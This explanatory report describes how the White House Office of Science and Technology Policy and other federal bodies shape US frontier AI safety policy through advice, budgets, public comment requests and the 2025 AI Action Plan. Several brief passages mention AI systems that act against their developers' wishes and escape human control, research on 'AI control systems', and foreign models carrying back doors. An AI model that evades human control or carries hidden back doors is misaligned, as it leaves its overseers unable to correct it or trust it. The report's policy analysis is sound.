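# How US federal science and technology offices shape frontier AI safety policy

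## Which federal offices make science and technology policy, and what can they do?

The term "frontier AI" covers the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and their developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. These models can write software, answer expert questions in biology and carry out long tasks with little supervision. US policy on frontier AI safety deals mainly with three risks: cyber attack, biological misuse and loss of control. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help criminals or foreign states break into computer systems. A model with expert knowledge of biology might help someone produce a dangerous pathogen. A model that acts with some independence might do things that neither its developer nor its user intended, and be hard to stop.

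Congress has put no single agency in charge of these risks. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide from the fellowship organisation Horizon, lists six White House offices, a group of outside advisers, and ten departments, agencies or families of agencies with some part in the work. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is one of the smallest of them. It advises the president on how science and technology bear on his decisions.

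### OSTP's statute

Before 1976, presidents chose their own science advisers and advisory boards, and often disbanded the ones they inherited. After Richard Nixon abolished the White House's science advisory structure, Congress created the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) through the National Science and Technology Policy, Organization, and Priorities Act of 1976. *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (Blevins, 2023), an overview written for Congress's research staff, the Congressional Research Service, treats the act as the point at which science advice stopped depending on each president's discretion. Abolishing OSTP would take an act of Congress, though a president can still ignore it.

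The current text of the statute sits in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* title. The director's primary function is to give advice, inside the Executive Office of the President, on the scientific and technological side of issues that reach the highest levels of government. Four further duties follow:

- to advise the president on science and technology in areas of national concern, among them the economy, national security and health;
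- to evaluate the scale, quality and effectiveness of the federal effort in science and technology;
- to help the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) review the research budgets of all federal agencies;
- to help the president lead and coordinate the government's research programmes.

Under this list, the director can advise, evaluate, assist and aid, but cannot give orders to an agency, let alone a company.

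The U.S. Code's *Office of Science and Technology Policy* (2011) subchapter lists the director's practical powers. He may hire staff, pay for outside studies, set up advisory panels and hold hearings around the country. He advises the National Security Council on science and technology when asked. He may use the staff, equipment and information of other bodies, but only "with their consent". Each federal agency "is authorized to furnish" the information he needs, but this wording does not require it to do so. The subchapter does not let him demand documents from private companies.

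The statute also does not settle whether OSTP should favour caution or speed. It tells the director to carry out technology assessments, which compare the probable costs, benefits and impacts of different ways to handle a problem. It also tells the director to find federal rules that "interfere with desirable technological innovation" and recommend their reform or elimination. An administration could use these tasks to address worries about either AI or its regulation, and OSTP's priorities have changed with the president. Blevins describes an office under Joe Biden with six policy teams, one of which worked on reducing catastrophic risks from technology. Biden's OSTP published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", a set of five principles for automated systems, in October 2022. The office had three divisions in Donald Trump's first term, and its stated priorities in his second term centre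 on American leadership in AI, quantum computing and biotechnology.

### The director's second post

The president appoints the director of OSTP and up to four associate directors with the Senate's consent, and may designate one of the associate directors as US chief technology officer. Presidents have often left the associate director posts empty. In February 2023 all four were vacant, and Blevins found that the policy teams were led by deputies who didn't need Senate confirmation. When all four posts are vacant, the director is the only Senate-confirmed official in the office.

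The Senate confirmed the current director, Michael Kratsios, on 25 March 2025. He is also assistant to the president for science and technology, the post usually called "science adviser". The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a July hearing, explains that the adviser's post, unlike the director's, needs no Senate confirmation and allows confidential advice to the president. Congress cannot make a president give both posts to one person. George H. W. Bush, Bill Clinton, Barack Obama and Biden did so, but George W. Bush did not, nor did Trump in his first term.

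The second title, assistant to the president, makes Kratsios part of the president's own staff, and Blevins notes that it may bring more status and more contact with the president than the directorship does. It also complicates accountability. Congress created the director's job and funds his office, so its committees have clear grounds to question him about both. But the executive branch has claimed that close presidential advisers are immune from compelled testimony. Various committees have rejected that claim, and by the time Blevins wrote, the only court to address it directly had rejected it too. The dispute has not kept Kratsios from testifying. He appeared before a Senate subcommittee under both titles on 10 September 2025, and he was the only witness on the House committee's list for 22 July 2026. His two posts carry different obligations, though, and a senator's question about what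 he told the president in private concerns his role as adviser, even if he is testifying as director.

### Staff and budget

The administration asked Congress for $7.965 million for OSTP in fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The figure comes from the White House's *Executive Office of the President* (2026), the federal budget chapter on the president's own offices. Congress enacted the same amount for 2025 and 2026, and Blevins records the same amount for 2023, so inflation has reduced the budget's real value for several years. Pay and benefits take roughly $7 million of it.

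The same chapter allows a comparison with OSTP's neighbours. Staff numbers are full-time equivalents, one of which is one person's work for a year.

| Office | Request for 2027 | Staff, 2025 (actual) | Staff, 2026 (estimate) | Staff, 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSTP | $8.0 million | 24 | 33 | 33 |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | $17.1 million | 40 | 55 | 55 |
| National Security Council | about $14 million | 61 | 55 | 55 |
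| Office of Management and Budget | $146.1 million | 500 | 554 | 645 |

The official figure of 33 undercounts the people who work at OSTP because it leaves out those on other bodies' payrolls. The office has long borrowed civil servants whose home agencies keep paying them ("detailees"), staff on temporary assignment from universities or state governments, and fellows whose salaries often come from scientific societies or foundations. OSTP told the Congressional Research Service that in February 2020 it had 25 political and career staff, 3 consultants and 43 people on loan or fellowship. A staff list from October 2022 had 136 names, in a period when the budget estimate was between 33 and 46. Borrowing lets a director expand the office without asking Congress for money, but it also means that many of the people who advise on a technology have another employer to go back to. Blevins lists possible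 conflicts of interest among the issues Congress should watch.

### The other White House bodies

The National Science and Technology Council coordinates research policy between departments. President Clinton created it by executive order in 1993. The president chairs it and cabinet secretaries are members, but it rarely meets at that level. OSTP staff and lower-ranking agency officials do the work in committees, subcommittees and working groups. Participating agencies cover the running costs, which were about $18 million in 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, an older report, reports that some experts have complained that the council has too little authority over the agencies it is supposed to coordinate.

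The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) gives the president advice from outside government. A 1990 executive order created it, and every president since has re-established it. Its members are unpaid. They currently include Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI models run on, and the technology investor Marc Andreessen. Both have money at stake in AI policy. Members are likely to have such interests because the orders draw them from outside the federal government, and the people who know an industry best tend to work in it. The experts who doubted the coordinating council's authority also thought PCAST had too little influence, but Horizon now counts PCAST's technology and finance executives among the people who have shaped AI policy.

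The defence authorisation act for 2021 created the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD). ONCD advises the president on cybersecurity and related emerging technology, and leads the coordination of national cyber strategy, so a risk that first appears as a cyber problem goes to ONCD before OSTP. For example, according to press accounts that Horizon cites, ONCD led much of the drafting of the executive order "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" of 2 June 2026 (the June 2026 order). The order gives Kratsios a consulting or reviewing role in many of its tasks.

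OMB has the strongest powers of any office on this list. It prepares the president's budget, releases appropriated money to agencies in instalments, and reviews agencies' draft regulations through its Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs. An agency that wants to issue a major rule on AI needs OMB's clearance but doesn't need OSTP's agreement.

The National Security Council advises the president on integrating domestic, foreign and military policy. Horizon describes it as an earlier hub for emerging technology policy, but the June 2026 order assigns it no role. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), a companion directive from the same month on AI in the national security agencies, assigns the national security adviser, Marco Rubio, to review several of the documents it requires from agencies. Rubio is also secretary of state.

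An AI "czar" is an informal name for a person the president picks to lead on AI across departments, and the czar's authority lasts as long as the president's backing. David Sacks held the role for AI and cryptocurrency and now co-chairs PCAST; he reportedly still had enough influence in 2026 to delay an early version of the June order. In October 2026 Trump turned to a different arrangement, a Super Intelligence Force under the director of national intelligence. Formal charts also leave out the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, whom Horizon places at the centre of the response to AI security in 2026. According to Horizon's guide, power in the White House is partly informal and can shift fast, so statutes don't reliably show which offices have the most power.

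### The agencies with staff, laboratories and legal powers

The agencies that can run tests, patch networks or bring cases are outside the White House. The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, some with classified facilities and some of the world's most powerful supercomputers. The National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, has deep technical expertise. Under the June 2026 order, its director decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue binding directives on the security of civilian federal systems. The FBI investigates computer crime. The Commerce Department includes the standards agency NIST, whose Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates frontier models, and the Bureau of Industry and Security,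 which administers export controls. In June 2026, Commerce used those controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model.

NIST would have $853.9 million, more than a hundred times OSTP's budget, even after the deep cut that the administration proposed for 2027. But a large agency can still lack capacity. CISA, for example, lost about a third of its staff in the year before Horizon's guide came out, and had no Senate-confirmed director.

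Which agency leads depends a good deal on which risk emerges first. The Treasury had little to do with AI policy at the start of 2026. By June, the executive order had given it major tasks because the new models threatened software that banks rely on. Horizon expects different agencies to lead if the next shock is biological, but acknowledges that its predictions may be wrong.

### What a White House office can and cannot do

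With no laboratories and no enforcement staff, an office such as OSTP works in four ways.

It advises. This is the statutory core, and the hardest part to observe from outside, because the most important advice is confidential.

The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) coordinates agencies mainly through the budget. Each year it collects their views on research priorities and writes a joint memorandum with the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The latest, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Kratsios, 2025), went to the heads of all executive departments and agencies on 23 September 2025. Agencies then draft their budgets with OSTP's advice and send them to OMB. OSTP and OMB check the proposals against the president's priorities, and OSTP comments on them while the agencies negotiate funding with OMB.

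The office can convene people through the panels and public hearings its statute provides for, but an invitation from the White House has influence even when no statute provides for it. In April 2026 Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of large AI and technology companies about the security of their models. Horizon notes that neither the June order nor NSPM-11 gives the vice president's office any formal task.

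OSTP also drafts policy for the president. It led the drafting of the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 AI strategy. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *AI've Got a Plan* (2026), the printed record of the September 2025 hearing, Senator Ted Budd thanked Kratsios for laying the groundwork for an executive order on supersonic flight. Drafting probably gives a small office its greatest influence, since text the president signs can direct agencies many times the office's size.

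Acting alone, an office such as OSTP generally cannot make rules that bind the public, because that requires power delegated by Congress. Congress has occasionally told OSTP to set policy. In 2007, for instance, it required principles on the open release of research by federal scientists, but that task concerned federal agencies and their staff, not the public. OSTP also cannot spend other agencies' money. It can argue for a larger AI testing budget throughout the budget process, but the president, the OMB director and the cabinet decide, and Congress appropriates the money. OSTP cannot punish companies either. If a developer breaks a promise to OSTP, the office can complain, tell the president, or ask an agency with legal powers to investigate whether the developer violated an existing law.

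The instruments of policy differ accordingly in whom they bind and how long they last.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Whom it binds | How it can be undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for information (a public notice that asks for comments) | OSTP or any agency | Nobody | Nothing to undo; the office can set the answers aside |
| Plan or strategy | The White House, often on an OSTP draft | Nobody by itself; agencies act on it with their own powers and money | The president replaces it or lets it lapse |
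| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies; private parties only where a statute gives the power | The same or a later president revokes it, a court blocks it, or Congress overrides it by law |
| National security memorandum | The president | The agencies it names, mostly in defence and intelligence | The same or a later president rescinds or replaces it |
| Voluntary agreement | An agency or the White House, with companies | The signatories, as a promise that courts will not normally enforce | Either side walks away |
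| Legislative recommendation | The president, or OSTP at his request | Nobody until Congress passes a law | Congress declines to act |
| Agency rule | An agency with power from Congress | Companies and individuals within the statute's reach | A new rulemaking, a court ruling or an act of Congress |

OSTP can issue requests for information in its own name and write plans and recommendations, but none of these binds anyone. An executive order is the most forceful instrument an OSTP draft can become without another body's consent, and it is also the easiest of the forceful instruments to reverse. *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the administration's web page on the subject, lists eleven executive orders from January 2025 to June 2026. The earliest, dated 20 January 2025, revoked a set of earlier actions, including Biden's 2023 order on AI safety.

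At the September 2025 hearing, Budd, a Republican, recalled that many had feared the Biden order was over-regulatory and would suffocate start-ups. Tammy Baldwin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, wanted policy and strong oversight to provide clear guardrails for AI development. The Biden order lasted about fifteen months. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the full committee and favours light regulation, argued that Congress must legislate, citing Kratsios's testimony that the executive branch can only go so far.

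## How does a public request for information become federal AI policy?

OSTP sought public comments on AI through three requests for information (RFIs) in 2025. In February it asked what the AI Action Plan should include, in April what a new federal research plan should include, and in September which federal rules hinder AI. More than 10,000 people and organisations answered the February request. The AI Action Plan followed in July and covers testing, research and emergency planning for frontier AI.

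### From the notice to the comments

On 23 January 2025, Trump signed an order that put the science adviser, the AI czar and the national security adviser in charge of developing an AI action plan. Two weeks later, the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) appeared in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices. The request carried the foundation's name because OSTP did not run the process alone. The coordination office for Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD), which supports federal computing research, published the notice and collected the responses for OSTP, which had good reason to use another office because its own staff was small.

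The main question in the two-page notice is which policy actions deserve the highest priority in the new plan. It lists about twenty suggested topics, including chips, data centres, energy, cybersecurity, safety standards, export controls and "risks".

Commenters could choose their topics, but the notice had already set the plan's purpose, which was to sustain American dominance in AI and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation. It also criticised Biden's repealed AI order for restricting private development. Anyone who wanted new duties for AI developers therefore knew before writing that the administration had just removed some.

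Commenters had 37 days, until 15 March, to send one response each of up to 15 pages, by email or post. They had to give a name and include a set statement that the government could reuse the contents "without attribution". Officials could therefore copy a paragraph into the plan without saying whose it was, which makes influence harder to trace.

In the February notice, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) promised only that comments would be "taken into consideration". Its September request, *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), stated outright that OSTP would not respond to individual submissions and that receiving a submission would not oblige it to pursue the ideas in it.

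On 24 April, 40 days after the deadline, NITRD posted 10,068 comments online. It described these as the comments "responsive" to the request, so staff had presumably set others aside. The White House (2025) presented the number as a sign of how deeply Americans care about the future of AI. But neither the notice nor the comments page covers how officials read, sorted or weighed the comments.

### How rulemaking differs

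An agency that wants to make a binding rule normally has to follow a stricter procedure, called notice-and-comment rulemaking. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, it publishes a proposal, takes comments and explains its final choice. It must also answer significant comments, roughly those that raise a problem serious enough to cast doubt on the rule. If the agency ignores one, a court can set the rule aside. People who answer an RFI don't have a specific proposal to criticise, or this route to court if the agency ignores their comments.

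Even when officials have a duty to answer comments, they give some more attention than others. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), a legal article on AI and the administrative state, cites an Environmental Protection Agency air quality rulemaking that drew 700,000 comments. Agencies that receive so many already have to decide which to read first. The article proposes that agencies use AI to group comments by the issues they raise, and disclose how much weight each kind of comment gets. Form letters would then count as evidence of public concern but not as independent technical evidence. An office that runs an RFI could use the same method, but nobody could make it publish the groups or answer the points in them.

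Some governments respond to public comments on policy. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compares how three governments used public comments on AI. Australia's industry department linked people's concerns to specific measures, including a temporary expert group to design guardrails. Colombia's government claimed that citizens' feedback had "improved" its AI roadmap, but it released the final version six days after the consultation closed and kept the draft's structure and content. In the United States, the head of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, said in March 2024 that his agency had "listened to concerns" about open AI models. The agency's report did not show how the comments had affected the report.

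An RFI has advantages over rulemaking. OSTP went from notice to finished plan in under six months, while a major rule can take years. It also asked for comments before it had a draft to defend, when good ideas are easiest to adopt. Because a plan isn't binding by itself, there is less reason to make officials justify each choice in it.

### Who answered in February

A week after the comments went online, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, released a searchable database of them. It used AI to extract the recommendations from all 10,068 submissions. Individuals sent 9,313 of these, or about 93%. Roughly 40% of those individuals were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym, and more than 90% of their submissions were extremely short.

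That leaves 755 submissions from organisations. *AI in every home*, an analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, gives the same figure. The submissions came from companies, non-profits, state and local governments, and professional and scientific bodies. If each had used the full 15 pages allowed, officials would have had 11,325 pages to read from organisations alone.

These counts of who wrote don't measure whom officials listened to. The 7% may well have mattered more than the 93%, because a long filing that names agencies and legal powers is easier to turn into policy than a two-line message.

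Just Security, a website on national security law and policy, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, the Business Roundtable, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the research organisation MITRE among the respondents. Companies made different requests. Writing for OpenAI, its vice president for global affairs, Lehane (2025), proposed that companies work with the government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis" and that those taking part get protection from liability, including preemption of state rules on the security of frontier models. He cited 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year, and acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress.

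Anthropic (2025) also wanted a federal body to test frontier models, but it argued that the government should require developers to test for critical national security risks if evidence showed that AI systems posed them. As a first step, it proposed giving the government enough expertise to gather and judge that evidence. Its own tests, and voluntary exercises with the US and UK safety institutes, had shown that its newest model was getting better at supporting some aspects of biological weapons development. The two developers therefore disagreed about whether companies should eventually have to use the federal body.

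### What the plan contains on frontier risk

The administration published the plan on 23 July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), a plain-text copy in an online archive of AI policies, has three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The actions relevant to frontier risk are spread across all three rather than grouped in a pillar of their own.

**Model evaluation.** The administration argues for testing frontier models on national security grounds. The most capable systems may soon help people carry out cyber attacks or develop chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. American developers are in the lead, so the risks in their models are an early indication of what adversaries will have later. Under the plan, CAISI leads the testing of frontier systems, working with their developers and with agencies that specialize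 in weapons and cyber risk. It also leads the assessment of adversaries' AI systems, which could contain back doors or spread foreign influence.

Several other actions support this work, though none requires developers to hand over a model. Agencies are to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers. CAISI, the national security agencies and research institutions are to build and update evaluations. NIST is to publish guidance that helps federal agencies run their own tests, and CAISI is to host meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers compare methods.

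Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, and robustness researchers try to make models work reliably under attack or with unusual inputs. The plan says that developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for ambitious research, is to lead a programme on interpretability, robustness and "AI control systems", with CAISI and the National Science Foundation. The plan also calls for a hackathon in which academics would test AI systems for weaknesses.

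The stated reason for this research is that the military can't rely on systems it doesn't understand. That is a real safety concern, but a narrower one than many researchers have. No action in the plan mentions an AI system that escapes human control. The DARPA programme comes closest, because control methods developed for defence could also help contain a system that acts against its developer's wishes.

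Some companies make DNA to order, and someone could try to buy a dangerous genetic sequence from one of them. To improve biosecurity, the plan would require every institution that receives federal research money to use suppliers that screen orders and verify their customers. It also calls for enforcing this requirement instead of relying on institutions to attest that they comply. OSTP is to bring government and industry together to find a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers, which would help them detect a buyer who splits an order between several companies.

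NIST, including CAISI, is to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to give incident response teams standards and equipment for AI failures. The government is to revise CISA's cyber incident response playbooks to cover AI systems. The Department of Homeland Security is to set up a centre where operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies, can share information about AI security threats. These measures deal mainly with AI as part of a computer network that could fail or be attacked.

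The plan assigns these jobs in a way that fits OSTP's size. It names CAISI in more than a dozen actions, while OSTP leads three: the request for information on federal rules, the new research and development plan, and the talks on DNA orders. OSTP shares the lead with Commerce and the National Security Council on a fourth, exploring whether advanced chips could report their location to keep smugglers from diverting them. All four involve asking, writing or convening, while the testing and technical work goes to larger agencies.

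### How six safety requests fared

Several policy groups sent OSTP detailed proposals on frontier safety, including METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. METR's *Response to Request for Information* (2025) asked for formal standards on how and when developers should measure critical capabilities. It also asked the government to prepare stronger measures in case they were needed, such as a duty to report training runs above a certain scale, so that officials would at least know which systems were at the frontier.

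The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) put more weight on theft and sabotage. It recommended that NIST write security standards for model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy to get the whole model. The standards would match the top two levels of a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Those levels are meant to withstand the most capable state hackers.

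Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, focused on terrorism. It asked the government to keep and strengthen the screening of DNA orders. It also proposed requiring any developer of state-of-the-art models that wins a federal contract to show that its systems have safeguards against helping people make weapons of mass destruction. The Institute for Progress (2025) argued that companies underinvest in making models reliable and understandable because commercial applications pay better. It asked for an interpretability project comparable in ambition to the Human Genome Project.

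The table compares these requests, and the one from OpenAI, with the plan.

| Request | Closest match in the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation: keep and strengthen the screening of DNA orders | Screening becomes a condition of federal research funding, with enforcement | Adopted |
| Lehane, for OpenAI: a single voluntary "front door" for testing, with protection from state rules on frontier models | CAISI tests models in partnership with developers; there is no protection from state rules | Adopted in part |
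| Institute for Progress: a very large interpretability project | DARPA leads a research programme, with no stated size or budget | Adopted in part |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy: NIST security standards for model weights | Agencies write standards for high-security data centres and help developers protect their technology | Adopted in part |
| METR: prepare a duty to report large training runs | None | Absent |
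| Americans for Responsible Innovation: weapons safeguards as a condition of federal contracts | A contract condition on ideological bias, but none on weapons | Absent |

A proposal labeled "adopted in part" can differ greatly from what the plan contains. OpenAI got roughly the testing arrangement it described, but not the legal protection that would have made it attractive to companies. The plan directs agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related funds, and to limit the money if those rules would make it less effective. It also recognizes that states may pass "prudent laws". This puts financial pressure on states but leaves their laws in force.

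The last row is the most revealing because the administration was willing to use federal contracts to influence how companies build their models. Under the plan, agencies would buy large language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias". So a general reluctance to use contracts this way can't explain why the plan has no weapons condition. The plan gives no reason, but officials may have thought that voluntary testing would be enough or that the extra condition would slow down purchases.

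Other requests had little or no visible effect on the plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted protection for employees who report dangerous activity at AI companies, even when the activity isn't clearly illegal. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposed a council of experts that the White House could convene quickly when a new AI threat appeared. METR wanted the government to measure how far AI companies were automating their own research, because AI that speeds up AI development could advance too quickly for people to supervise. The plan calls for studies of AI's effect on jobs and its adoption by businesses, but not of automation inside AI companies.

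### Why a match does not prove influence

The table doesn't establish which requests influenced the plan, because a request can match the plan without having changed it. This can happen for several reasons.

OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and the three policy groups all asked for a federal centre that could test frontier models, though some wanted to keep the existing US AI Safety Institute and others were open to rebuilding or replacing it. The administration kept the institute under a new name, CAISI, and gave it a large role. The decision can't be attributed to any single filing, and officials might have kept the institute even if nobody had commented.

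Some commenters asked for things the government already did. Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, wanted to preserve OSTP's own September 2024 framework for DNA screening. The comment did not give officials the idea, but it may have helped the framework survive a change of president.

Ideas can also reach officials by routes other than the RFI. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy asked for a study of how to verify a chip's location by measuring signal delays, and the plan calls for officials to explore location features on chips. This match seems to be stronger evidence of influence than a shared interest in "testing", because the idea is technical and unusual. Yet the institute had published a paper on it in April 2024, and the Institute for Progress also proposed relaxing export limits for chips with location features. A White House official could have read the paper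 or met its authors before the RFI. Lehane likewise drew most of OpenAI's proposals from an "Economic Blueprint" that the company had already published.

Commenters also adapt to their audience. In their filings, OpenAI and the policy groups quote the president's order or describe their proposals as ways to beat China. A group that leaves out the requests it expects to fail will have a high success rate, even if nobody reads its filing.

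Better evidence would come from drafts written before and after 15 March 2025, notes from the staff who read the comments, or the drafters' own accounts. A distinctive phrase that appeared first in one filing and then in the plan would also be some evidence. The public can request records under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies may withhold drafts and internal advice.

The plan's omissions are better evidence of the limits of the process. A duty to report training runs would have been a new requirement on developers, and the notice inviting comments had already stated a policy against burdensome requirements. Comments probably had more effect on details, such as which agency should lead a programme or which technology deserved a study, than on the plan's direction. This is an inference from the texts, but it fits a process in which the president set the goal and then asked the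 public how to reach it.

### From plan to action

Trump signed three executive orders alongside the plan, covering ideological bias in AI the government buys, permits for data centres, and exports of American AI. IAPP points out that these orders, unlike the plan, bind federal agencies. None is mainly about model evaluation, interpretability, biosecurity or incident response, so the plan's actions on frontier risk began with weaker backing than those on growth and procurement.

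They are also hard to track because the plan sets no deadlines or budgets for them and doesn't require agencies to report progress. Many begin with verbs such as "support", "prioritize" and "encourage", which don't specify how much an agency must do. An agency could say it supports the science of evaluation after holding only two meetings.

A few of the plan's tasks are concrete enough to check. OSTP did the first half of its RFI task in September 2025, when it published the request on federal rules. The second half, working with agencies to take "appropriate action" on the answers, has no clear end point. Model evaluation went ahead, and CAISI was testing frontier models by 2026. In its June 2026 order, the administration kept the plan's idea of testing with developers but gave one of the most important decisions, which models count as covered frontier models, to the director of the National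 Security Agency. The plan had not given that agency a task by name.

Completing the other actions would leave visible evidence. DARPA's programme would have a budget and research contracts, CISA's playbooks would have new AI sections, and the information-sharing centre would have members. The rule on DNA orders would appear in the terms of federal research grants, with penalties for institutions that broke it. An announcement alone would be weak evidence that an agency had done the work.

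The plan also depends on CISA, which has lost staff, and on NIST, CAISI's parent agency, which faces a proposed budget cut for 2027. An agency with fewer people and no deadline is likely to put its legal duties first, though neither fact proves that a particular task failed.

### The September request: which rules hold AI back?

The plan's first recommended action is a request for information on federal rules. OSTP issued the request in its own name on 26 September 2025 and took comments through the government's online portal until 27 October. It was much narrower than the February request.

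OSTP's argument was that most federal rules date from before modern AI and assume that a human being is doing the work. A person makes the decision, can explain it, supervises the process and takes legal responsibility. Safety certification, for example, often assumes a product that stays the same after approval, while an AI diagnostic tool may change with every update. OSTP sorted the resulting barriers into five groups:

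- rules that fit AI badly, but that an agency could apply flexibly through waivers or pilot programmes;
- laws that can't accommodate AI at all, for instance because they require a human decision-maker, so that Congress or a full revision of the regulations would have to change them;
- laws that probably cover AI but come with too little guidance for companies to know how to comply;
- rules aimed directly at AI, such as guidance that stops federal employees from using it on their work computers;
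- problems inside organisations, such as staff who don't know that a waiver exists.

OSTP then asked six questions. It asked which uses of AI were blocked by federal rules, and requested the exact legal citation where possible. It also asked about waivers that agencies could use but didn't, changes that would make incompatible laws workable, and the kinds of guidance that would clear up uncertainty. The last question was about organisational problems.

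OSTP can be criticized because all six of its questions were about rules that get in the way. None invited a suggestion such as requiring developers to report dangerous test results. The Action Plan doesn't tell any agency to ask about risks that existing rules fail to cover. Officials who rely on the answers could therefore learn much more about the burdens of regulation than about the harms it prevents.

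There is a reasonable case for the approach. In the notice, the Office of Science and Technology Policy rejected "complete de-regulation" as a way to get the benefits of AI. It argued that good policy protects the public interest and that people won't adopt AI they don't trust. One question asks how to change incompatible laws while keeping their original objectives. Another asks for clearer standards and guidance, which would add federal text in some areas. A hospital worried about unsafe diagnostic software could respond to that question by asking for a testing standard. A narrow question with legal citations also gives agencies something they can act on, which an open invitation like February's often doesn't.

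Comments also can't repeal a rule. To repeal a binding regulation, an agency normally has to propose the change, take comments on it and answer the significant ones. Defenders of the rule can object at that stage and can challenge the repeal in court. The criticism is therefore more persuasive about the agenda than about the final result. The September request affects which rules officials look at first, and people who want to keep those rules must respond later, one proceeding at a time.

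The request for information probably has little direct effect on frontier safety. OSTP's examples are medical devices, telehealth, vehicles and office computers, where the rules apply mostly to people who use AI, and few federal rules applied to the developers of frontier models. A change to certification or human-supervision rules could still matter a good deal once hospitals and transport companies start running frontier models in those systems.

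### The April request: a plan for research

NITRD asked for public input again on 29 April, five days after it posted the February comments. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025) sought comments on a new plan for federal AI research by 29 May. OSTP wanted to rewrite the Biden administration's 2023 research strategy and set federal priorities for the next three to five years.

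The notice explains why the government should pay for AI research when companies spend so much on it. Companies favour work that will earn money soon. Neural networks and reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding good results, came out of government-funded research before they had commercial value. Federal money should therefore go to work that serves the country but won't pay a company back quickly. The suggested topics included standards, security and reliability, and systems that remain robust in changing conditions.

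This argument applies well to safety research. A company benefits immediately from a more capable model, but a method for detecting hidden flaws also helps its competitors and the public, so no company has enough reason to pay for all of it. The Institute for Progress had made a similar case in its February filing, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had asked OSTP to include critical AI security technologies in the next research plan.

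NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025) contains 332 submissions to this request, about a thirtieth as many as in February. The subject was more specialised, and the notice asked for two pages if possible and ten at most. OSTP also planned to reuse the February comments, so it didn't necessarily have less material.

The timing weakened the exercise, though. The research plan had to align with the Action Plan, which came out nearly two months after comments on the April request closed, so people commented without having seen it. The Action Plan then set some of the research plan's priorities, including fundamental advances in interpretability, control and robustness, and research into new kinds of AI. People who had asked for these in May couldn't know whether their requests had made a difference.

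The April notice set no date for the finished research plan, and on 23 July 2025 the Action Plan still called it "forthcoming". The delay matters for frontier safety because the Action Plan relies on the research plan to guide federal research spending. The commitment to prioritize interpretability remains a statement of intent until OSTP publishes the research plan and agencies fund it.

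## What do officials tell Congress, public audiences and other governments?

After the AI Action Plan was released, Kratsios had to defend it before the congressional committees that write AI bills and oversee the science agencies. He testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 and a House subcommittee in January 2026. Between the hearings, Trump also assigned him to help draft a federal law that would displace state AI laws. Congress had not passed such a law by December 2026. Abroad, the administration rejected global governance of AI but agreed with China to set up a channel for AI incidents.

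### Four ways to inform Congress

Public testimony puts an official's position on the record. The witness submits a written statement, reads a short version aloud and answers each member's questions in turn. Members can then send more questions in writing. In September 2025, senators had a week to send theirs, and Kratsios had until 1 October to answer. Lying to Congress can be a crime whether or not the witness is under oath. A committee can require an oath, but the Senate Commerce Committee's printed record doesn't show Kratsios taking one.

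Officials use closed briefings for information they can't or won't discuss in public, such as an unfixed software flaw or intelligence about a foreign AI developer. If the information is classified, the briefing takes place in a secure room and members of Congress aren't allowed to repeat what they learn. Closed briefings don't normally produce a public transcript. Outsiders may hear of one from a committee notice or from members who talk to reporters afterwards, but a briefing may also take place without any public announcement.

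Congressional staff often send a draft bill to the agency that would carry it out, and officials there point out errors or suggest wording. These exchanges usually stay private. When a bill nears a vote, the Office of Management and Budget may publish a statement of the administration's position.

The last channel is a formal legislative recommendation, in which the president tells Congress what laws he wants it to pass. The Constitution gives him this role, but a member of Congress still has to introduce a bill.

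| Channel | What it is for | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Public testimony | Explaining policy and answering criticism | Video, written statements and often a printed transcript |
| Written questions after a hearing | Getting a precise answer or a commitment | The answers, if the committee prints them |
| Closed or classified briefing | Sharing sensitive facts, often about a current threat | Usually nothing beyond the fact that it happened |
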